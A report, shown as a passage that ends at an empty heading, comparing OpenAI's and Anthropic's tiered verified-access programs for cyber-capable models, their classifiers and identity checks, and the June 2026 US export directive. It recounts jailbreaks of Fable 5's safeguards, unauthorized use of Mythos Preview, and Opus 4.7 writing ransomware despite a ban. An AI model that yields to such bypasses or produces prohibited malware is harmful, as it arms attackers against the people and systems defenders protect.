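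If a thief copies a firm's API key, which works like a password for software, the list of approved network addresses stops him from using it on his own computer. An identity check alone wouldn't prevent that. The list doesn't stop a dishonest employee in the firm's office, so for that risk OpenAI relies on monitoring and, according to International Business Times Australia, on checks that the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

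Some security researchers complain that Blue, the lower tier, is still too restrictive and leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use a public model with its safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. The complaint is strongest for tasks that such a model can already do, because OpenAI's refusal then hinders only the defender. If a task needs Astra's level of skill and no public model has it, the refusal may hinder the attacker too. Independent researchers have the most reason to object, since they can't apply for Red.

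OpenAI has become stricter about giving individuals access to Red. Its August announcement described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations, but by November its help page restricted Red to organisations, with some exceptions.

### Getting approved and staying approved

An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also runs know-your-customer checks and looks at other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion, which concerns how much good the applicant could do, fits poorly with the company's earlier reluctance to decide who gets to defend themselves. A volunteer who looks after one charity's website is a legitimate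 defender, but may struggle to show much effect on the wider ecosystem.

Applicants can't contest two of OpenAI's limits. OpenAI rejects applicants whose verification shows that they are under 18, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in some regions, which effectively bars people who live there. Its troubleshooting page attributes the regional limit to current identity-verification and eligibility requirements but doesn't list the regions.

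Sources differ on when the security-key rule took effect. In May OpenAI said that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, from 1 June. In August it announced that all individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware keys from 1 September, and Biometric Update reported the same date. The current help pages give existing users until 1 October 2026. In Biometric Update's report, the September date applied to existing members too, so OpenAI probably postponed their deadline by a month.

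The key has to be a separate physical device, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. A user who loses every key and every recovery code may lose the account for good. If a user turns the security setting off, OpenAI can withdraw their access to Daybreak, and they have to verify again with no guarantee of approval.

The rule also has a gap, because some people had individual access through employer-managed accounts, which can't use Advanced Account Security. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* gives a first-hand account from a user who had been a member since April with a work email address. OpenAI's support staff suggested switching to a personal account. The user did so and passed Persona's identity check, but then got a message that the identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible.

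Organisations follow a different route that relies more on a contract. Under the terms OpenAI published in August 2026, the customer vouches for its answers and must report any material change. It may give access only to its own staff who need it, for defensive and authorised work, and may not share or sell that access without written consent. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If someone misuses the customer's credentials and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover the cost, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. OpenAI can't watch every employee of every customer, and these terms give customers a strong reason to do so themselves.

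Under additional terms, government users may use their version of the program only for approved government missions or infrastructure, and not for offensive operations. Contractors may use it for that government work but not for their own general security.

### What approval leaves blocked

Approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on. In an organisation, an administrator enables it only for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users who sign in with ChatGPT then switch it on before making a request. API requests that didn't specify a setting got the highest tier available to the customer with older models, but get standard safeguards from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards. This keeps standard safeguards on most of an approved firm's use of the models and reduces them only for the work that needs it.

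Even with Daybreak on, OpenAI may block, slow or reroute a request before the model finishes answering it, and the model may decline on its own. OpenAI says this can happen when a request looks high-risk or offensive, or is too ambiguous to answer safely. Red users can also face these blocks.

Approved firms also can't pass these capabilities on to their own customers by building Daybreak into a product, since OpenAI hasn't checked those customers. Security vendors that want to do so must use a separate partner program. These rules let OpenAI avoid some of the trouble that banks have with correspondent accounts.

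### The verification fault

On 19 August 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced the two tiers, users began to report that their Blue access had disappeared. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user who had completed verification only on 11 August reported that the program's page now prompted them to start again, as if they had never applied. Someone who appeared to be on OpenAI's staff replied that a technical issue had affected a limited set of users, and told them to look for an email about verifying again.

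OpenAI later wrote on its help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised. Anyone who reapplied would be reviewed under current requirements, but OpenAI did not promise to restore their access.

OpenAI doesn't explain the fault on the help page. The wording seems to suggest that the process had approved some people without checking them correctly, and that OpenAI withdrew those approvals once it noticed. In that case, an unknown number of users had reduced safeguards for days or weeks, though OpenAI hasn't reported any misuse by them. The system may instead have lost the records of people who had passed properly.

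Several users in the thread said they couldn't get back in. One claimed that the new process marked every attempt as failed, even when Persona accepted the ID, and shut people out after three tries. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is an account by a user who had been in the program for more than a month. After the fault, the user reapplied as OpenAI instructed and received a notice that either their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff confirmed the original fault but said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

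Some of these people may never have qualified, in which case OpenAI was right to refuse them at the second check. Others may be genuine defenders who lost a working tool because OpenAI made a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which, and the users can't easily find out, because support staff don't give details of the checks behind a refusal.

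## Anthropic: one model with two sets of safeguards, and three levels of verified access

Anthropic has mostly kept one model and varied the safeguards around it, whereas OpenAI trained separate models that refuse less for its most trusted cyber customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of chosen organisations. Two months earlier, it had withheld its strongest model from the public altogether.

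### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to fix what they could first. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

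Anthropic granted access to the model itself and chose who received it. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including power and water utilities, telecoms companies and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

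Anthropic judged each customer largely by how many people would suffer if somebody hacked the customer. This is unusual; a bank, for example, assesses how likely a customer is to launder money. A small security firm with a spotless record would do badly on Anthropic's test. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access.

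Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member of the group reportedly worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's earlier practices.

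Anthropic confirmed only part of this. In Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Its members never applied for access, so no check on applicants could have caught them. Better control of logins at the vendor might have stopped them. Anthropic's later rules cover account security at length.

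### One model, released twice

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and offered Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two have the same underlying model and the same price, but different safeguards. Classifiers check requests to Fable for signs that they concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. If the classifiers find any, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the Glasswing partners.

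Anyone could already use the model, so Anthropic restricted access to the reduced safeguards. On ordinary tasks such as translating menus, a user would notice no difference between Fable and Mythos. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no fallback to Opus, and the company considers Fable's performance in those sessions effectively the same as that of Mythos. On offensive cyber tasks, the difference was almost total. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests when the classifiers were on and the fallback was off.

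Under Glasswing alone, the public had no access to the model's skill at law, physics or ordinary programming because of its cybersecurity abilities. The June release withheld much less, but it relied much more on the classifiers to prevent misuse. An outsider needed somebody's login to misuse Mythos Preview, whereas a Fable user already has the model and can get the abilities of Mythos by fooling the classifiers, without anyone checking who he is.

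Anthropic tested for this before the launch. The cyber tests in which Fable made no progress involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker. In a separate bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they report, testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour). However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use them at scale.

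Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, again share one model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless but that have a small chance of being dangerous. Anthropic calls this extra band of blocked requests the *safety margin*, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

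The margin allows for the classifiers' mistakes. If they blocked only requests that looked harmful, an attacker could get an answer by making a harmful request look slightly more innocent than it was. With a wide margin, the request has to look very innocent. The margin also limits the effect of small jailbreaks. A trick that shifts the classifiers' judgement a little will usually get the user an answer from inside the margin, where answers are mostly harmless.

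Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The finding led to US export controls and the suspension of both models until 1 July. Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the same exploit demonstration, and all of them could, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the bypass had exposed routine defensive work and nothing special to Mythos. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but other people can repeat the comparison with weaker models.

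Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, a much weaker model will do some of the work the classifier blocks, so blocking that work does little to hinder an attacker.

The margin affects people who have done nothing wrong, some more than others. A programmer who occasionally trips the classifier is inconvenienced but still gets a useful answer from Opus 4.8. A security analyst is affected more, because their everyday work is close to what the classifier blocks. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research and labs at Anthropic, told Axios at the launch that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable might turn away some legitimate security work. In return,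 the public got the rest of the model sooner, which Anthropic says is why it accepted the false alarms.

Better classifiers can block fewer harmless requests. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 60 per cent fewer for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, they distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, without adding risk. Knowing who the user is still helps when a request is ambiguous.

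### Identity checks and the first verification program

Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity in April 2026. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that holders of certain consumer accounts had to provide a government ID and a live selfie. The process, described in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, resembles OpenAI's and uses the same document-checking company, Persona. Persona collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them to train its models.

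Anthropic is less clear about what triggers the check. A user may see the prompt when trying to use "certain capabilities", as part of routine "platform integrity checks", or because of other safety and compliance measures. The first is a capability-based trigger, but an integrity check could depend on almost anything about the account. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out that Anthropic hasn't specified the use cases, so a user who gets the prompt can't easily tell whether the request or the account caused it.

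Forrester, a research firm, expects the checks to deter some hackers and make it easier to link activity to a person. It also expects some users to switch to providers that don't require checks, or to run a model on their own computers. Users who fail the check can try several times and then contact Anthropic, which promises to look into it. That is at least more encouraging than OpenAI's statement that it can't override results.

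The first Cyber Verification Program also began in April, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, and had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the requests that the classifiers blocked into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stayed blocked for everyone, while program members could do high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton (2026) reported that Anthropic approved him within days, that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust", and that Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him despite the ban.

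With only one level of access, the same approval had to cover an analyst who takes malware apart and a tester who writes exploits, so any check was likely to be too strict for the analyst or too lenient for the tester. The program also covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. A security team that wanted Mythos had to get into Glasswing, which had no regular application process.

### The three levels since October 2026

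On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes into a new Cyber Verification Program with three levels, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports. Every level includes the same models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The level determines which requests those models will answer, whereas OpenAI's Daybreak reserves some models for its higher tier. The table condenses Anthropic's terms as they stood at the start of December 2026.

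| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks; development of exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
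| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Cap on users | None by default; an individual's approval covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification; a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of the team's or firm's standing and skill | Verification and a description of the work, plus authority to test such systems and a list of activities that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
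| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; devices the organisation controls; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand | None; Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government |

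An organisation that applies for one of the higher levels and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits. Anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days.

The US government takes part only in reviews for Specialized Access, the level for teams that attack power grids, flight systems or bank-transfer networks with the owners' permission. Anthropic doesn't explain in its terms what the officials examine or whether they can veto an applicant. Running such a system isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most companies that run one.

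As an exception, existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without fresh approval for the models they already use. Anthropic chose many of them because a successful attack on them would be so damaging, but it judges new applicants by a different test. A power company that accepted an invitation in June can therefore get the fewest cyber blocks, while a similar company that applies in November will probably get Defense Access. The first company may have no more need for offensive testing than the second.

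Anthropic tested the access levels on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. It gave Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that, without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

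Those 34 successes are a rate of 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a rate of 67.6 per cent for the model with no safeguards. Red Team Access thus opens essentially everything in this benchmark, so the benchmark can't measure what Specialized Access adds. On these figures, the largest increase in what a user can do comes between Defense and Red Team. Anthropic's checks also increase most there, because it stops accepting individuals and starts asking for background checks. The four successes under Defense Access are harder to judge, because the classifiers may have missed something they should have blocked, or the model may have found a route that used only permitted steps.

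### What stays prohibited

At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The rule on stated intent will catch only careless criminals, since others can leave their intent out of the request.

A Specialized team with permission may look for ways into a power grid's control system, but may not use one to cause a blackout. At the Red Team level, Claude also blocks actions that could cause widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security. The two levels therefore differ partly in the kind of system a team may test. Approval at any level changes only the cyber safeguards, so a tester with Specialized Access who asks about biological viruses faces the same biology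 safeguards as before.

Members should also expect mistakes in the other direction. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block work that a member's level allows.

### How the customer and the request interact

The freelance penetration tester who qualified for OpenAI's lower tier would also start at Anthropic's lowest level, Defense Access. She applies as an individual, shows her passport and perhaps takes a selfie. If Anthropic meets its target, she has access two days later. Claude will then help her take malware apart and check whether a reported flaw is real. It may still refuse to develop an exploit or help with a penetration test, because those tasks fall under the Red Team level, which individuals can't apply for, however good their record.

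She can use her new access for bug bounties, which Anthropic counts as *internal use* if she does them independently and within the bounty's rules. Security work for her paying clients is *external use* and needs a separate approval, even when the same work would be allowed on her own systems.

Suppose she sets up a company to get Red Team Access. A testing firm can support its application with one proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year and publish information about its testing services. It also needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months. Her firm wouldn't meet these requirements because she is its only tester. It could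 apply with a recent CVE credit instead if it were credited with discovering a flaw, though Anthropic says the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

These rules would turn away a firm registered last month, whether by a criminal or by two excellent testers. A larger organisation with an in-house team can instead show a security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The organisation also names the team and its lead, gives evidence of the testers' skill, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

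In October Anthropic also listed reasons why it might not approve an organisation. For example, the organisation's main business might not be defence against attacks, it could be legally compelled to hand over access, or its customers might be mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Anthropic said it was more cautious about firms with such customers because of the higher risk that the capabilities would be passed on or repurposed. Government red teams can still apply for Red Team Access themselves. A government team that tests its own agency's network may well be easier to assess than a contractor that could use the same skills for several clients.

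Each approval covers one Claude organisation, meaning a particular account with Anthropic, so a company with several must apply for each. Approval doesn't automatically give everyone in the organisation access. In Claude Console, where developers manage their use of the models, an administrator assigns the access to a *workspace*, a separate area with its own users and settings. On Enterprise plans, the administrator assigns it to a role. The company can therefore give its penetration testers Red Team Access and the rest of its security staff Defense Access, and leave the finance department with the ordinary safeguards.

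For the two higher levels, the company can add only people from the team it named in its application. Every administrator in the Console counts toward the cap on seats, so a company with 70 testers and six administrators who don't test anything is one over the Red Team limit. Every workspace then loses access until the company removes someone.

Team plans, which are for smaller groups, don't allow this kind of separation. They can have only Defense Access, which applies to every user. If a company has one security engineer and 40 salespeople on a Team plan, all 41 get the reduced safeguards. Anthropic has checked the company and asked about its security work, but the salespeople don't do any.

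### Work for clients and products for outsiders

A penetration-testing firm earns its money by testing other people's systems, so Red Team Access is of limited use to it until Anthropic also approves its external work. This work is usually a *managed service*, in which the firm's staff use Claude on the client's systems, review the results and deliver a finished product such as a report. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The firm must apply separately for each service and name a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. A firm that serves clients without this approval breaks the terms and can lose its place in the program.

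Products pose a harder problem, because the customer operates them. In a *constrained product*, such as a scanner that returns a list of suggested patches, users can't tell the model what to do or see its raw output. Anthropic accepted no products when it revised the program in October, but it has since opened applications for constrained ones at the Defense level, provided data retention is on. It isn't yet accepting *unconstrained products*, which are all other products for customers, including those that let them prompt the model.

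*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasoning. The danger is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly. A user who can get only a patch or a security alert has much less to misuse. Anthropic had already applied this idea in its own tool, Claude Security. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to use it to scan their own code with Mythos, even if they aren't in the verification program. The tool returns findings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each patch.

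This works like the small life-insurance policy in the banking rules, where a built-in limit replaces some checks. The comparison isn't perfect, because a list of unpatched flaws in someone else's code can help an attacker. But he would first have to obtain the code, and he couldn't use Claude Security to write the exploit.

### Data retention and the change on 15 December

The program's data-retention requirement builds on a rule from June, when Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. The June rule also applies to Fable users, because the model's strength triggers it. Anthropic said the records would help it detect attacks spread over many requests.

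Some customers have an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. According to the April application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, they weren't eligible for the first program. Now an organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the program for internal work without retention. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until that is ready, only exempt organisations can join the program through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of the warnings that Anthropic's automated systems raise.

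Retained data helps Anthropic notice misuse, but someone who steals a member's login can do harm before anyone looks. The security controls are meant to make such a theft harder. Anthropic relies on organisations to confirm that they have most of these controls in place, but it enforces some through its own software. For example, a Console workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Those settings are stricter about API keys than the application checklist, which calls for Red Team and Specialized applicants to replace their keys at least every seven days. The setup instructions call for them to turn keys off.

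On 15 December 2026, the rules for Defense Access will also become stricter. Members will need phishing-resistant multi-factor login, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived API keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, which lets a company's software prove its identity and receive a temporary credential instead of using a stored key. If someone steals the credential, it soon expires. A large security team may already have this set up, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source project and runs Claude from a script with a key in it will have to rebuild the script to keep access.

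## Limits by nationality, ownership and location

Companies and governments also restrict access to AI models by a customer's nationality, the country the customer is in, and who owns the customer's company. A penetration tester who doesn't qualify for the higher levels of OpenAI's or Anthropic's programs can earn a certificate or join a bigger firm and apply again, but she can do little about her nationality. In June 2026 the US government restricted access by nationality so broadly that Anthropic switched off two models for everyone.

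### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Claude Fable 5 became public, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic would need a licence from the Commerce Department before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever they were. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited export-control laws, but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

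These laws can also apply inside the United States, where giving a foreigner access to controlled technology may count as a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office was therefore in the same position as a customer in Toronto. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered its own foreign staff. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that many of them need the company's models for their work.

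The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. By about 10 p.m. they had lost access to Fable.

Anthropic's ID checks covered only some users, and many IDs, such as an ordinary American driving licence, don't show whether the holder is a citizen. Even a passport wouldn't always have shown whether someone could use Fable, because US export rules don't normally treat permanent residents as foreign persons. A French citizen with a green card could probably have kept using it.

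Business customers were even harder to check, because Anthropic knows which company holds an API key but usually not which person is using it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that foreign employees or contractors might reach the models indirectly, through internal tools, automated agents or software that switches to the latest model automatically. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

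### A concern about the model, a rule about the customer

Officials acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. That concern is about what the model will do, whoever is using it. An American criminal who learned the method could have used it as easily as a foreign one. Lutnick's rule would have left that American's access in place, while it cut off harmless users abroad, such as a nurse in Toronto who used Fable to translate menus.

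The directive combined customer-based and capability-based triggers by restricting foreigners' access to only two models. A foreigner needed a licence for Fable but not for an older Claude model. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The design failed in practice because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. Even if it could have, the Commerce Department could hardly have reviewed applications one by one for a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

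Nationality makes more sense as a trigger if officials mainly feared foreign governments, and there are signs that they did. One of the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on concerns technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter with the company.

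A rule aimed at China and Russia would have been much narrower. Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, according to Axios, so the directive mainly extended the exclusion to people from allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. The British banking rule on high-risk countries goes by residence rather than nationality. A wide nationality rule catches a Russian agent who carries a Canadian passport, but not one who carries an American passport or pays an American to use the model for him.

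Lawyers at Mayer Brown doubt that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Earlier US rules on AI exports concerned model weights, which a company can send abroad like any other file, whereas a customer of a hosted model receives only answers. The department said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export unless the underlying technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the department doesn't yet have that power.

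### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do everything the bypass had got Fable to do. The models it tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, the directive denied Canadians capabilities they could get from a Chinese model.

This was Anthropic's own test, and other accounts of the bypass differ. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration as minor and previously known. Mondaq, citing public reporting, describes a bypass that gave access to Fable's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws. The government hasn't published its evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the official response "seems way out of line" with Amazon's report. Her opinion is some evidence because she had read the report, although Anthropic gave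 it to her.

Anthropic's comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Someone more persistent might have been able to get something more dangerous with the same method. Officials had to decide before anyone had finished checking.

The security case for the directive rests partly on this uncertainty. A provider can restore access later, but it can't take back an exploit it has given out. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. Officials had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A person familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

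A source at Anthropic gave Axios a different account, saying that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and wouldn't say what the threat was. Both accounts may be true. Either way, a threat is an argument for suspending the model quickly for all users, including Americans, and doesn't explain why officials chose nationality. They may have used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because these were the fastest legal tool available.

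### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic could then restore the model to some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable remained unavailable.

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. This order suggests that officials trusted their knowledge of the users more than they trusted Fable's classifiers. If the model's abilities had been their main worry, restoring Fable first would have made more sense, since it blocks requests that Mythos answers. Officials were now relying on the employer's standing instead of each user's nationality, so a French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos, while an American teacher couldn't use Fable.

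The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. SecurityWeek's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude Models After Cybersecurity Alarm* reports that Mythos 5 was still open only to US organisations the government had approved. Anthropic was negotiating to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier to block Amazon's technique, though this also caused more false alarms. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this opinion. If the researchers did think so highly of the old safeguards, the shutdown is harder to justify.

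MeriTalk reports that the government restored access after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and work more closely with officials. Anthropic promised them earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these published commitments involves nationality checks. The government lifted its restriction on one type of customer after Anthropic changed what the model would do for all customers.

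Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under its proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it takes the user further beyond what existing tools can do, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to turn into an attack, and is easier for others to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. The proposal gives governments a capability-based standard for deciding when to step in, which they didn't have in June. Someone other than the developer would still need to do the scoring.

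### Covered frontier models

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which uses a different trigger. Under the order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber abilities reach a threshold that officials set through a classified testing process. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting others.

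This trigger is capability-based and applies before the model has any customers. It covers only cyber abilities, so it wouldn't apply to a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking.

The order asks officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for new models. The licence that Lutnick demanded ten days later was based on export law.

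A customer's identity matters only when the developer and the government choose partners for early access. The order says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it sets no criteria for who qualifies. Elsewhere it tells officials to help small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A rural hospital would have been unlikely to join Project Glasswing, because Anthropic favoured organisations whose failure would affect far more people.

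The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but didn't publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

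Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends this secrecy on the grounds that the framework mostly gives the government a head start in understanding new models, and that a state would want to keep what it learns about attack and defence private anyway. The column also cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, a foreign model with the same abilities would not be vetted.

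De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review such models before release, but proposes that officials publish the threshold and keep only the tests secret. Export rules for encryption worked this way for decades. Companies could look up the key length that brought a product under control, but the government kept its assessment methods secret.

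The comparison is useful but somewhat inexact, because anyone can check the length of a key, whereas a model's measured hacking ability depends on which tests it takes and how much help it gets. Still, officials could describe what a covered model can do, such as break into a well-defended network without human help. That would give developers and customers a rough idea of whether a model was covered without revealing the tests.

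### The GPT-5.6 preview

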